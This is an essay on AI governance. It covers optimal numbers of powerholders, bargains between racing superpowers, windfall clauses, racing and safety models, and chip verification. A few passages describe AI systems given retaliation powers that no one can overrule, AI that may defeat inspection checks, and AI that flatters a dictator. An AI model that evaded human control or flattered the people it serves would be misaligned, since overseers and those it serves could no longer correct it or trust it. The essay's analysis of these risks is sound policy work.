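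One argument implies that the number of people in power hardly matters. If the universe is large enough, it may contain vast numbers of agents who make decisions much as we do but are too far away ever to affect us. Under *evidential decision theory*, a person should choose the act that would be the best news about the world. If she spends a dollar on the shared good, this is evidence that many similar agents elsewhere are doing the same, and she values what they create. If she spends it on copies of herself, this is evidence that they are spending on copies of themselves, which she doesn't care about. Forethought calls the resulting behaviour *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. It removes the temptation to free-ride, because an agent who keeps her money has to expect the others to keep theirs. Even a world dictator would have a reason to fund the shared good. But the argument depends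 on a disputed theory of choice and on a guess about how closely distant minds resemble ours, and Forethought's researchers disagree about how large the effect would be.

### A few saints among many powerholders

Moral public goods need many people who each care a little. In Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, a few people who care a great deal can be enough. The article sorts powerholders into types:

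- *Bodhisattvas* want to fill as much of the universe as possible with flourishing beings, which the model takes to be the correct goal. (The name comes from Buddhism.)
- *Rivals* want the same resources for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or untouched space.
- *Easygoers* resemble the majority in the galaxy division and want little beyond the Milky Way.

After an intelligence explosion, someone auctions off the resources in space. The easygoers bid for the nearby galaxies, so the distant ones are cheap, and the bodhisattvas and rivals divide those in proportion to their numbers. With B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the future achieves B/(B + R) of its possible value.

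Suppose each of N powerholders is a bodhisattva with probability p and a rival with probability q. The chance that all of them are easygoers is (1 − p − q)^N, and in that case nobody uses the distant galaxies for anything of value. Otherwise, the bodhisattvas' expected share is p/(p + q). The expected value of the future is therefore

p/(p + q) × (1 − (1 − p − q)^N).

If bodhisattvas and rivals are each one person in 10,000, this comes to 0.01% with a single ruler, about 9% with 1,000 powerholders, 43% with 10,000 and 50% with 100,000. Each additional powerholder raises the chance of including a bodhisattva, but once the group is large enough to probably include one, adding more people would bring in rivals at the same rate as bodhisattvas.

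Forethought then adds *destroyers*, any one of whom could ruin everything, for instance by setting off a physical catastrophe that spreads through space. If each powerholder is a destroyer with probability d, the formula becomes

p/(p + q) × ((1 − d)^N − (1 − p − q − d)^N).

The results for p = q = 1 in 10,000 are:

| Powerholders | No destroyers | Destroyers 1 in a million | Destroyers 1 in 10,000 |
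|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% | 16% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% | 0.002% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% | Practically 0% |

The best number of people to hold power is about 26,500 if one person in a million is a destroyer, and about 5,500 if one in 10,000 is. Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that a single person could do so much damage, because the others could refuse to let anyone leave the Solar System without proof of good behaviour. If they can do this reliably, only the column without destroyers matters.

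### From 10,000 to a million

Forethought's estimate of the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and 1,000,000. This combines several models, and the inputs are mostly guesses.

To estimate how common bodhisattvas are, Forethought guesses that 0.1% to 50% of people are committed enough to doing good, that 10% to 50% of those would reflect on their values in the right way, and that 1% to 100% of those have the right moral intuitions to start from. Multiplying these gives anywhere from one person in a million to one in four. Forethought then assumes that rivals are about as common as bodhisattvas, or at least within a factor of a thousand, since both care about distant galaxies. On these assumptions, adding powerholders helps until there are about 100,000 to a million of them.

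The assumption about rivals matters most. The earlier rough guess was that one person in a thousand is an altruist, and that altruists make up one in a hundred of the people with roughly linear preferences. About a tenth of all people would then be rivals. With that many rivals, the formula levels off at 1% of the possible value after a few dozen powerholders. Forethought acknowledges that a few bodhisattvas achieve little if more than 10% of powerholders are rivals. In such a world, most of the hope would lie in persuading the rivals to fund a moral public good.

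Forethought guesses that people value a moral public good somewhere between a millionth as much as their private good and just as much, with each tenfold step in that range equally likely. A deal would then be worthwhile half the time with a thousand powerholders, two-thirds of the time with 10,000, and every time with a million, assuming they can coordinate.

Having more people in power could also improve their values. A dictator may hear only from subordinates and flattering AI systems, who have no reason to argue with him. Even ten or a hundred equals could correct this, provided they talk to each other. In a somewhat larger group, someone is more likely to notice a moral idea that everyone else has missed, or to have an AI search every known moral view for such ideas. Forethought thinks 10,000 people would be enough for that. The risk of including a destroyer also suggests a limit of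 about 10,000. Forethought estimates that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million is a destroyer, though it calls this a wild guess.

Forethought still believes that the best number of powerholders is probably higher than its models suggest. The models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the way people would gain it. A coup is illegitimate, and the people who succeed at one are unlikely to be a random sample of humanity. The models also assume that value is linear in resources. If the correct moral view has diminishing returns, the case for many powerholders is probably stronger.

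Another assumption is that powerholders differ from each other as much as two randomly chosen people do. Employees of one AI company who seized power together would probably be much more alike, so a thousand of them might offer little more variety than a few dozen strangers. Forethought expects the problem to be less serious if power passed gradually to everyone who owns capital. By its estimates, reducing the number of powerholders from eight billion to a few million would lose little value, while reducing it further to a handful would lose nearly all of the value. It concludes that preventing a coup by a small group is especially important compared with preventing more gradual concentration, such as rising wealth inequality.

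## Should rivals agree to share before they know who will win?

The most likely winners of a race to transformative AI could prevent an extreme concentration of power by promising to share what they win. In March 2026 Forethought argued that they would have to make this promise before any of them knows who will win. Similarly, a homeowner and an insurer can agree on a contract that suits them both only before lightning strikes the house, because afterwards the insurer would just be giving the homeowner money.

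Some deals would never be made if people followed the usual advice to put off lasting decisions about the future until they know more and have had time to reflect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of two rivals who would each prefer a guaranteed 20% of all power to a 20% chance of having all of it. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share. The same can happen within a country. Nearly all Americans might agree today that no small group should be able to seize the government, but people who later come close to having that power will resist any rule against it.

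### Ten thousand units or one

In Forethought's main example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, and the other will fall to 1. Both have logarithmic preferences, so every tenfold increase is worth the same to them.

Each side's *certainty equivalent* is the guaranteed amount that it considers just as good as the gamble of racing. If each tenfold increase adds 1 to utility, and 1 unit is worth 0, then 10,000 units are worth 4. At even odds, the race is worth 2 on average, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Each side would therefore accept anything above 100 units instead of racing. Together they need only 200 of the 10,000, which leaves a surplus of 9,800.

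If the leader wins with probability p, its certainty equivalent is 10^(4p) and its rival's is 10^(4(1 − p)). The surplus is

10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p)).

The last column of the table adds the split that the Nash solution would give on these numbers:

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader accepts | Least the rival accepts | Surplus | Rival's units under the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
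| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | about 1,150 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 | about 620 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | about 150 |

Some deal is possible unless one side is certain to win, but both sides will accept an even split only if neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning. The two sides don't have to agree on the odds. If each believes it has a 90% chance of winning, each demands 3,981 units, and there is still enough for both. But the ecologists and animal welfarists, who had less to fear from losing, could not make a deal once each side put its chance of winning at 65%.

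### What a year's delay costs

Suppose the odds are even today, and both sides expect next year's results to move them to 90–10 in favor of one side or the other. If they sign now, the surplus is 9,800. If they wait, it will be 6,016, whichever side is ahead.

On average, waiting reduces the surplus, even though the odds could also become more even and increase it. Today's odds already reflect everything the two sides know, so they can't expect the odds to move in either direction. But the surplus falls more when the odds move away from even than it rises when they move the same distance toward even. With a leader at 80%, the surplus is 8,409. If news is equally likely to move the leader to 95% or 65%, the surplus would be 3,689 or 9,577, an average of 6,633.

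The leader may want to wait anyway. If the two sides always split the surplus equally, a leader at 80% gets about 5,790 units today and either 8,150 or 5,190 next year. It considers that gamble as good as a guaranteed 6,500, so it prefers to wait. The rival considers waiting as good as a guaranteed 2,980. These two amounts add up to only 9,480, so the rival can offer the leader 6,600 now and keep 3,400, which leaves both better off than waiting. Forethought concludes from this kind of reasoning that rational rivals should settle as early as they can.

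### If one side wants everything

These results depend heavily on the assumption of logarithmic preferences. With linear preferences, each side values the race at about 5,000 units when the odds are even, so together they demand everything there is and no surplus is left to share. The same is true at all other odds.

Sharing then makes sense only if the race itself destroys value. If a war would destroy a fifth of a 10,000-unit prize, the two sides together can expect about 8,000 units from fighting, and a deal saves the other 2,000. A deal saves the same amount whatever each side's odds of winning, so the parties lose nothing by finding out who is ahead, provided they settle before the war.

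The example also assumes that losing is a disaster. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and points out that losing would be much less frightening without one. If the winner got 7,500 units and the loser 2,500, the surplus at 50-50 odds would be only 1,340 units, even with logarithmic preferences. The two sides would gain less by sharing, but would also have less reason to race.

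A country's citizens may be risk-averse while the people who negotiate for them are not. A president might want to rule the world, for example, or a moral movement might want every galaxy for its ideal society. Suppose two sides with even odds of winning are dividing 10,000 units, and one has linear preferences while the other is more cautious and has logarithmic ones. They can still reach a deal, because the first needs at least about 5,000 units to accept and the second only 100. Under the Nash bargaining solution, however, the first side gets about 8,600 units and the cautious side gets 1,400, so leaders have a reason to seem more willing to gamble than they are.

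The builder of the gigantic happy brain, who values resources by their square, would demand 7,071 units in exchange for an even chance of winning everything. A cautious rival could still accept that, but two such builders could never make a deal.

### Betting on the size of the total, or on a moral question

Forethought describes two other kinds of early deal, which suit individuals better than states. In one, the parties don't know how much there will be to divide. The woman who insured a risk-averse man against a poor future made this kind of deal, which raised her average from 55 units to 66.

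Her gains are limited because she owns only 10 units in the poor future and can't give him more than that. Her best possible deal is to give him all 10 in return for 50 units in the rich future. Her average would then be 75, and he would be no better off than without a deal.

Two people who feel the same about risk can also make such a deal if one of them has more use for resources in some futures than in others. A philanthropist who wants to improve the course of AI might buy options on shares in AI companies, because these pay most if AI advances quickly, which is when she expects her money to do the most good.

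In the other kind of deal, the parties bet on an unsettled moral question. In Forethought's example, Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that the best future is the one with the greatest total wellbeing, and that each unit of resources would then do 100 times as much good. Ben has no strong moral views and values resources equally either way. Each will own 50 units. Ben agrees to give Ava all his units if this view of the best future turns out to be true, and she agrees to give him 6 of hers if it doesn't. On average, Ben ends up with 50.4 units instead of 50, while the good Ava expects to do rises from 545 to about 1,040.

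Ava can at most roughly double her impact, because Ben has only 50 units to sell. Two great powers of similar wealth would face the same limit. In a large market where few people shared her views, she could bet everything she owned and have 500 units if the theory were true, which would multiply her expected impact by about 9.2. The limit there is one divided by the probability of the theory, which is 10 in this case, even if she thought each unit would do a trillion times as much good.

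Somebody has to decide who has won. Ava and Ben could agree in advance to ask a future AI model, and settle the exact wording of the question, the date and the tests of fairness that the model must pass. If the model reached no conclusion, the deal would lapse. They would have to trust that the developer had not built in an answer. People also rarely agree that a moral question has been settled.

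The law might not help them either. If a government auctions resources in space, people can deposit their stakes with a third party today, and the winner can bid with the money. Governments have created such markets before. The first US auction of radio frequencies raised more than $600 million, though the idea had seemed a joke at first. If a government instead gives every citizen a share of the stars, Ava will receive most of her wealth after she makes the deal. Forethought notes that courts in most common-law countries will not generally enforce a promise to hand over income from a contract that doesn't exist yet.

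### Who would make the winner pay?

No court can make a superpower give up half of what it has won. If the two powers agree on 5,000 units each, a side with logarithmic preferences will keep the deal as long as its chance of seizing everything is below about 92%. A side with linear preferences will break the deal once its chance exceeds 50%. Sanctions and a bad reputation do little to deter a country that can dominate all others, so any method of enforcement has to keep each side's chance below its threshold for as long as the deal lasts.

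*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, preprint) shows how difficult this could be without enforcement. It models two states that each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that would harm both. Pausing can be in both states' interest if they consider the catastrophe bad enough compared with the benefits of winning. Uncertainty about who can win makes a pause easier to sustain. But the temptation to race is strongest when the states are almost level, because cutting a few corners could then decide the outcome. Forethought's surplus is also largest then, so the rivals who would gain most from a binding deal may be the least likely to keep a non-binding one.

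Forethought considers several ways of making a deal binding. One is for the two powers to grow at the same pace, watch each other closely and retaliate as soon as one pulls ahead. This can work if each can see how strong the other is, if no single act of cheating is decisive and if both care enough about the future. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow similarly relied on satellites and inspections, and one restricted missile defences so that both sides would remain vulnerable. But one side could develop a decisive technology in secret, and the other might be too weak to retaliate by the time it found out.

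A less ambitious deal could cover only the resources likely to be useful in the next 20 years, with new talks towards the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would prove to be. But the new terms would depend on who was stronger by then. If one side had a 95% chance of winning, the other could expect around 620 units under the Nash solution instead of 5,000. Knowing this, both sides might spend the 20 years racing to be ahead when the talks began.

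Each government could also put an AI system in charge of its retaliation and give up the power to overrule it, or install a system that would damage its own country if the government broke the deal. Forethought compares the first option to "Dead Hand", a mechanism for automatic nuclear retaliation, but expects that AI could respond proportionately to small violations. The other side would need to confirm that such a system would do what its owner claimed and had no hidden off switch. A false alarm would also be more dangerous if nobody could stop the response.

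Another option is a joint military force strong enough to defeat either side, run by AI systems that the two powers design together. In the past, whoever captured such a force could have ruled the world. Forethought hopes that joint design could make the systems tamper-proof and their motives easy to check, but nobody can yet check an AI system's motives reliably enough for this. The two powers could start smaller by merging some government functions, as members of the European Union did with trade policy and, in many cases, their currencies.

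Rivals who distrust each other's engineers might still be able to build shared equipment. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that each bloc could make its own security processor for every AI chip, and that the chip should lock if the two processors disagree. The blocs would still need a tamper-proof casing they both trusted.

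Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want to remove the reason to race by merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one and giving the new laboratory both governments' AI funding. It would build one model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The countries would also divide the computing power for running the models about equally, because a country with 10,000 times more computing power could run 10,000 times more copies. They think disarmament won't work because a country that gave up advanced AI would also give up the science, medicine and wealth it could bring. They also think a promise to share models won't work, since each country could keep its best model secret.

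The plan works only while the joint laboratory is the best in the world. A government could use what its researchers learned there in a secret laboratory at home. The other side would need to count chips to be sure of getting its half. Goldstein and Salib stress that a race also creates a strong incentive to attack, because a country that falls behind may see force as its last chance to stop its rival. That incentive would return if one side suspected the other of cheating.

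In a reply to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of Forethought's argument, one reader proposed that the two countries build a single superintelligence that pursues "the good" and could enforce the deal itself. Another reader wanted them to agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to make it safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty like this, led by the United States and China. The treaty could keep each side's odds of winning from shifting while they negotiated, but it would not settle how to divide the future.

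### What inspectors could check in 2026

Nearly all these methods require each side to know how much computing power the other has. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and asked which parts inspectors could enforce. They are fairly optimistic about chips in declared data centres. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see if the results match. As a last resort, they could have the power cut off. Inspectors could also track new chips from the factory, because very few companies can make the most advanced ones. Much of the equipment for this has only been proposed so far.

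The proposed tools differ in how soon anyone could use them. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), security features inside the chips would reveal the most about how the chips are used, but some existing chips might need replacing. Engineers could add external devices such as power meters to chips already in use. Aarne and Petrie also propose that inspectors take apart one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random, which would give them a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices.

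Hidden chips are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI has identified the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but it has located the facilities for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that something like a million chips would still be unaccounted for after further work. Satellites can usually find a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip for data centres, because it needs unusually large cooling equipment for its size. A site with 1,000 has the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. If a government actively tried to hide a site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice. (The figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.)

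A sharing deal could withstand more hiding of chips than a ban could. A hundred thousand chips are about half a per cent of the world's total, so hiding them would hardly affect an equal division of computing power, but it could defeat a ban on training dangerous models. However, a country with a secret and far more efficient algorithm might pull ahead using only chips it had declared. Inspectors would have to see what the chips were running to prevent this.

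Better AI could also make inspection harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that highly capable AI systems can't defeat. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't say how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home or respond to a violation, and a sharing deal would need to settle both.

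So far the US and Chinese governments have agreed on much less than this. In September 2026 they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two governments to set up a way to notify each other of dangerous incidents, but not to cooperate on technology. One of them, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, said the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up.

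In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made by AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the US government moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips in the same week as Bessent's remarks.

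### Signing before anyone understands the terms

The main objection to early deals is that people would bind themselves before they were wise enough to do so. Forethought worries about people who later realise that they reasoned badly even given what they knew at the time, as some sellers of Russian vouchers may have done, but it doesn't think bets should be forbidden just because someone always loses. Governments may also be unable to imagine all the possible outcomes. A treaty that divides territory and income would be of little use if something else turned out to be more valuable. The officials who sign it would also be committing a billion or more people who had not agreed to its terms.

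Forethought proposes tests of understanding, voiding rules and caps to protect people who sell future claims. These safeguards are harder to apply to states. People would disagree about how strict to make a test, as they do with organ donation and euthanasia, and if a superpower's government failed the test, nobody could exclude it from negotiations.

Rules for voiding a deal would be hard to apply to great powers. Courts already cancel contracts that people signed under duress or by mistake, but poor judgment alone is not enough. Forethought would accept broader grounds, with a court or an AI model as the judge. In a deal between great powers, the winner would be the one asking to cancel. It would have 10,000 units and a strong incentive to claim that the deal had been a mistake from the start. The judge would have to decide whether the mistake was real, and then make the most powerful country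 in the world accept the verdict.

A cap on how much anyone can commit looks more useful for states. We can apply the idea to the two great powers by having each promise to hand over a small part of its winnings, much as a company might pledge some of its future profits. At even odds, the results are:

| Share the winner hands over | Winner keeps | Loser has | As good to each side as a guaranteed |
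|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 1 | 100 |
| 1% | 9,900 | 101 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 1,001 | 3,000 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,001 | 5,000 |

A 10% pledge gives both sides 87% of the utility they would gain from an equal split, and even a 1% pledge gives them 59%. The first few units matter most to a loser who would otherwise have almost nothing. A small pledge also takes less from the winner, who then has less reason to break it, and it leaves most decisions to people who will know more.

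A side with linear preferences gains nothing from a small pledge of 10%, just as it gains nothing from an equal split. Such a pledge also leaves one country in control of 90% of everything. Forethought favours deals between great powers largely because they would keep more than one set of values in power, and a small pledge would do much less to achieve that than an equal split.

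## Why would AI developers and their host states share the gains?

AI companies could make the public a promise much like the small advance pledge between two rival states. Under a *windfall clause*, a company that doesn't yet know whether it will ever earn extremely large profits binds itself to give away part of them if it does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed the idea, according to the online entry *windfall clause*. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) developed it in detail.

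### What a windfall clause would take

O'Keefe and colleagues measure a company's annual pre-tax profit as a share of world output, so the thresholds rise as the world economy grows. They treat a profit of 1% of world output as a windfall. Their illustrative scale works like income tax bands. The dollar figures below assume world output of $120 trillion a year, roughly its present level.

| Profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Share of the profit in this band that the company gives away |
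|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Over 10% | Over $12 trillion | 50% |

A company with an annual profit of 2% of world output, or $2.4 trillion, would owe about $251 billion under the clause, about a tenth of its profit. Divided equally among eight billion people, that is $31 each per year. The clause could pay for a lot of aid, but equal payments to everyone would be too small to replace anyone's wages.

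The 1% band is meant partly to get companies used to paying, since a company that had already made small payments would find it harder to argue later that it never meant to be bound. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, the oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm with profits high enough to reach the band. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output.

AI developers are still far below the first threshold. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. It had its first profitable quarter that spring, with an operating profit of $974 million, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. At that rate it would make $3.9 billion a year, so its profits would have to grow about thirtyfold before it owed anything and about three hundredfold before it reached the 20% band.

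Even its revenue is too small. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* cites media reports of $16.8 billion for the third quarter, or about $67 billion a year, so Anthropic would owe nothing even if it had no costs. But revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, and a few more years of growth at anything like that rate would change the picture. (OpenAI's equivalent figures may not appear until 2027, when Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects it to list its shares.)

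The accounts also show why profit can be a poor measure. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports a half-year net loss of $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting charge arising because investors valued the company more highly. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a clause could use a company's market value instead, which is harder to push down without upsetting shareholders. The company might then have to pay in years when it made no profit.

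Anthropic also spent $8.9 billion on computing in that half-year, or 55% of its revenue. If most AI income goes to chip owners, as Growiec and colleagues expect, a clause that only developers sign would miss much of the windfall.

### Why a company might sign

O’Keefe and colleagues give three main reasons. A pledge could win goodwill from customers. It could also help with recruitment, since many AI researchers seem to prefer socially responsible employers. They cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. Finally, governments might be less inclined to seize a company or tax it heavily if their own citizens stood to gain from its success. This would matter most abroad, where a developer has fewer political friends. (O’Keefe's contact address was at OpenAI, which helped to fund the work.)

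These benefits only need to exceed the expected cost at the time of signing, which can be low. In a shorter paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. It would then owe $488 billion every year. Discounting future payments at about 10% a year, they put the expected cost in 2019 at $649 million, about 60% more than the most generous corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. (At exactly 10% it would be nearer $1 billion.)

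One argument that the pledge is legal is based on its low cost. Company directors in Delaware, where many large American firms are registered, may give to charity if the gift is reasonable, and courts judge a decision by what the directors knew when they made it. Facebook gave its chief executive share options in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. He later made $5.3 billion from them, but that did not make the original grant excessive.

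The argument gets weaker as the windfall becomes more likely or closer. If the same company had a 10% chance of reaching those profits in ten years, the expected cost would be almost $190 billion, which directors could hardly defend as a way to attract staff. A company is therefore most likely to sign while its prospects are poor or distant, just as rival states could most easily agree to share while the odds were even.

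### How a race lowers safety

Companies might have a further reason to sign if sharing the gains made the race for them less dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

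Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' *enmity*. When *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the enmity is 0.5 and both teams know that the leader is 0.2 ahead in capability. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the second team could win by going just below 0.6. Its expected payoff would then be about 0.6, compared with 0.4 if it let the leader win. So it would cut its precautions, and the leader would have to cut its own to stay ahead. This continues until the leader's safety level is down to 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. The second team then has no reason to cut further, because it would have to go below 0.2 to win and can already expect 0.2 by letting the leader win.

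More generally, the winner's safety is

s = Δ/e,

where Δ is its lead, and *s* cannot go above 1.

The table shows the average chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas for teams whose capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
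| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The AI race is more dangerous when teams know where they stand. A team that knows its rival is just ahead may win by cutting its precautions slightly, while a team that has no idea of its position gains little by doing so. Inspectors counting chips under a treaty would give teams this kind of knowledge, so counting chips without any power to stop the race could do harm.

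The model assumes that there is one winner, that a disaster is equally bad for everyone and that precautions always slow development. The pressure would be weaker if customers refused to buy from a careless developer.

### Pledging the prize

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a pledge to this model. The winner gives away a fraction τ of the prize to good causes. Firms like this less than keeping the money, but usually more than a disaster. If *d* measures their dislike of the donations on the same scale as enmity, a successful AI is worth

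- 1 − τd to the winner, and
- (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d) to each loser.

The difference between the two is (1 − τ)*e*, so a larger pledge makes losing less painful. Firms then have less reason to cut precautions.

Suppose two firms with an enmity of 0.5 sign before either knows how capable it will be. Without a clause, the chance of disaster is 23% and each firm's expected payoff is 0.58. If they pledge the entire prize, they have nothing left to race for, so both take full precautions, the risk of disaster disappears, and each gets 1 − *d* for certain. Both firms gain as long as *d* is below about 0.42. If *d* is 0.2, for example, each gets 0.8.

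With five firms, each can expect only 0.33 without a clause, so they would gain from pledging everything even if they valued a donated dollar at little more than a third of a dollar kept. Bova and colleagues find throughout the model that firms benefit more from a clause when the race is more dangerous.

The result depends on firms valuing the donations. If shareholders care only about money, *d* is 1, and a pledge shrinks the values of winning and losing by the same proportion. The firms then race as hard as before and end up with less.

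The risk also depends on the size of the pledge. In the two-firm example with *d* at 0.2, giving away half the prize reduces the risk from 23% to 13%. Giving away a tenth, as a firm earning 2% of world output would do on O'Keefe and colleagues' scale, reduces it only to 21%. A pledge that small would do little for safety, though it might help the poor.

Firms would also be tempted to free-ride on their rivals' caution, so Bova and colleagues suggest an assurance contract that every competitor has to sign. Getting everyone to sign is easier with a handful of developers than with 100 million citizens, though a new competitor could appear afterward.

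### When one firm is ahead

A clause can still work after the firms learn who is leading, if the lead is small. The next table keeps enmity at 0.5 and *d* at 0.2.

| Leader's advantage | Its safety without a clause | Smallest pledge that makes the race fully safe | Leader's payoff without a clause | Leader's payoff with that pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 83% | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 65% | 0.40 | 0.87 |
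| 0.4 | 80% | 24% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 or more | 100% | None needed | 1.00 | No pledge would help |

A leader with an advantage of 0.5 can take full precautions and still win. A pledge gives it nothing, so it would refuse to sign one and would regret any it had already signed.

Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would rarely want to withdraw once they knew their positions. This is hard to reconcile with their main example, which has two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 2. In that example, one firm leads the other by at least 0.5 in 56% of cases. With five firms, the best leads the second best by that much in only 24% of cases.

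Even a close race eventually has a winner, and the model assumes without explanation that the winner will share the gains as agreed. Rival superpowers also face this difficulty, which economists call a *commitment problem*, where a deal fails because one party will later have both the ability and a reason to break it.

A company is easier to hold to a promise to share than a superpower is, because a court can order a company to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about creative accounting and about firms that openly defy the contract, but both are familiar problems as long as the state remains stronger than the firm. The state must also want to enforce the clause. It may not want to if the money is meant for the whole world, because its judges would be sending abroad a fortune that the government could have taxed.

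### Low prices instead of large profits

A developer could also spread the gains by charging low prices. Korinek and Schnidman, in *Distributing the Windfall from Transformative Technologies*, argue that this does more good than extracting large profits. The developer can charge less in poor countries, where people need the benefits most. It can also raise growth by prioritizing research and investment over consumption when it decides how its AI is used. Korinek and Schnidman add that the developer must pay particular attention to safety, because competitive markets would provide too little of it.

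Low prices help because a monopolist turns away customers who would pay more than the cost of serving them. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, describe the choice with the formula

(P − C)/P = M/ε,

where P is the price, C is the cost of supplying one more unit, and ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. M reflects the firm's motives and equals 1 if it only wants profit.

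Suppose a unit costs $10 to supply and ε is 2. A firm that wants only profit would charge $20. One that gives weight to everyone's welfare might have an M of 0.5 and charge $13.33, and one that ignored profit would charge $10. A firm that worried mainly about disrupting the job market might have an M of 1.2 and charge $25 to slow the replacement of workers.

Lehr and Restrepo apply this to 525 occupations in the United States, supposing in each case that an AI can do the job at half the cost of a worker. They find that a firm which cares about welfare should price closer to cost. The gains in efficiency are much larger than the harm from greater inequality, since the workers who lose are not mostly poor. They make an exception for the very short run, when workers have had no time to adjust. (Their model leaves out catastrophic risks, and Restrepo advises Anthropic.)

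This is good evidence about replacing one occupation at a time, but weaker evidence about replacing all of them at once. A lower price helps people in proportion to what they buy, and someone who has lost her wages and owns nothing can't buy much at any price. If chips are scarce, the developer can't serve everyone who wants to buy at $10. It would have to ration access, and the customers it chose could resell the service at the market price and keep the difference.

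A low price is also easy to reverse. A developer could keep its prices low until its customers depended on it, then charge as much as they would pay.

### Shares for everyone

The essay *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that a windfall clause takes effect only after wealth has become concentrated, and argues for spreading the opportunity to benefit from AI widely before that happens. Worldwide share ownership is one way to do this. In 2025 Bostrom proposed a model he calls *open global investment*, in which one or more companies develop advanced AI and people, governments and charities all over the world can buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them, impose special taxes on them or force foreigners to sell their shares.

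Bostrom thinks property rights are more reliable than a new institution designed for AI. A windfall clause mostly benefits people with no power over the company, whereas under his model many rich and powerful people in many countries would own part of it and would lose if someone seized the company. Rival states would also have a little less reason to race, since they would profit from the leader's success.

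He compares this with a project owned by the US government. Global wealth has a Gini coefficient of about 0.89, and he guesses that the figure for share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96, because Americans are only 4.2% of the world's population. By this measure, the stock market is slightly more equal than nationalisation, though both are extremely unequal. The comparison assumes that ownership of the AI company would be distributed like share ownership in general.

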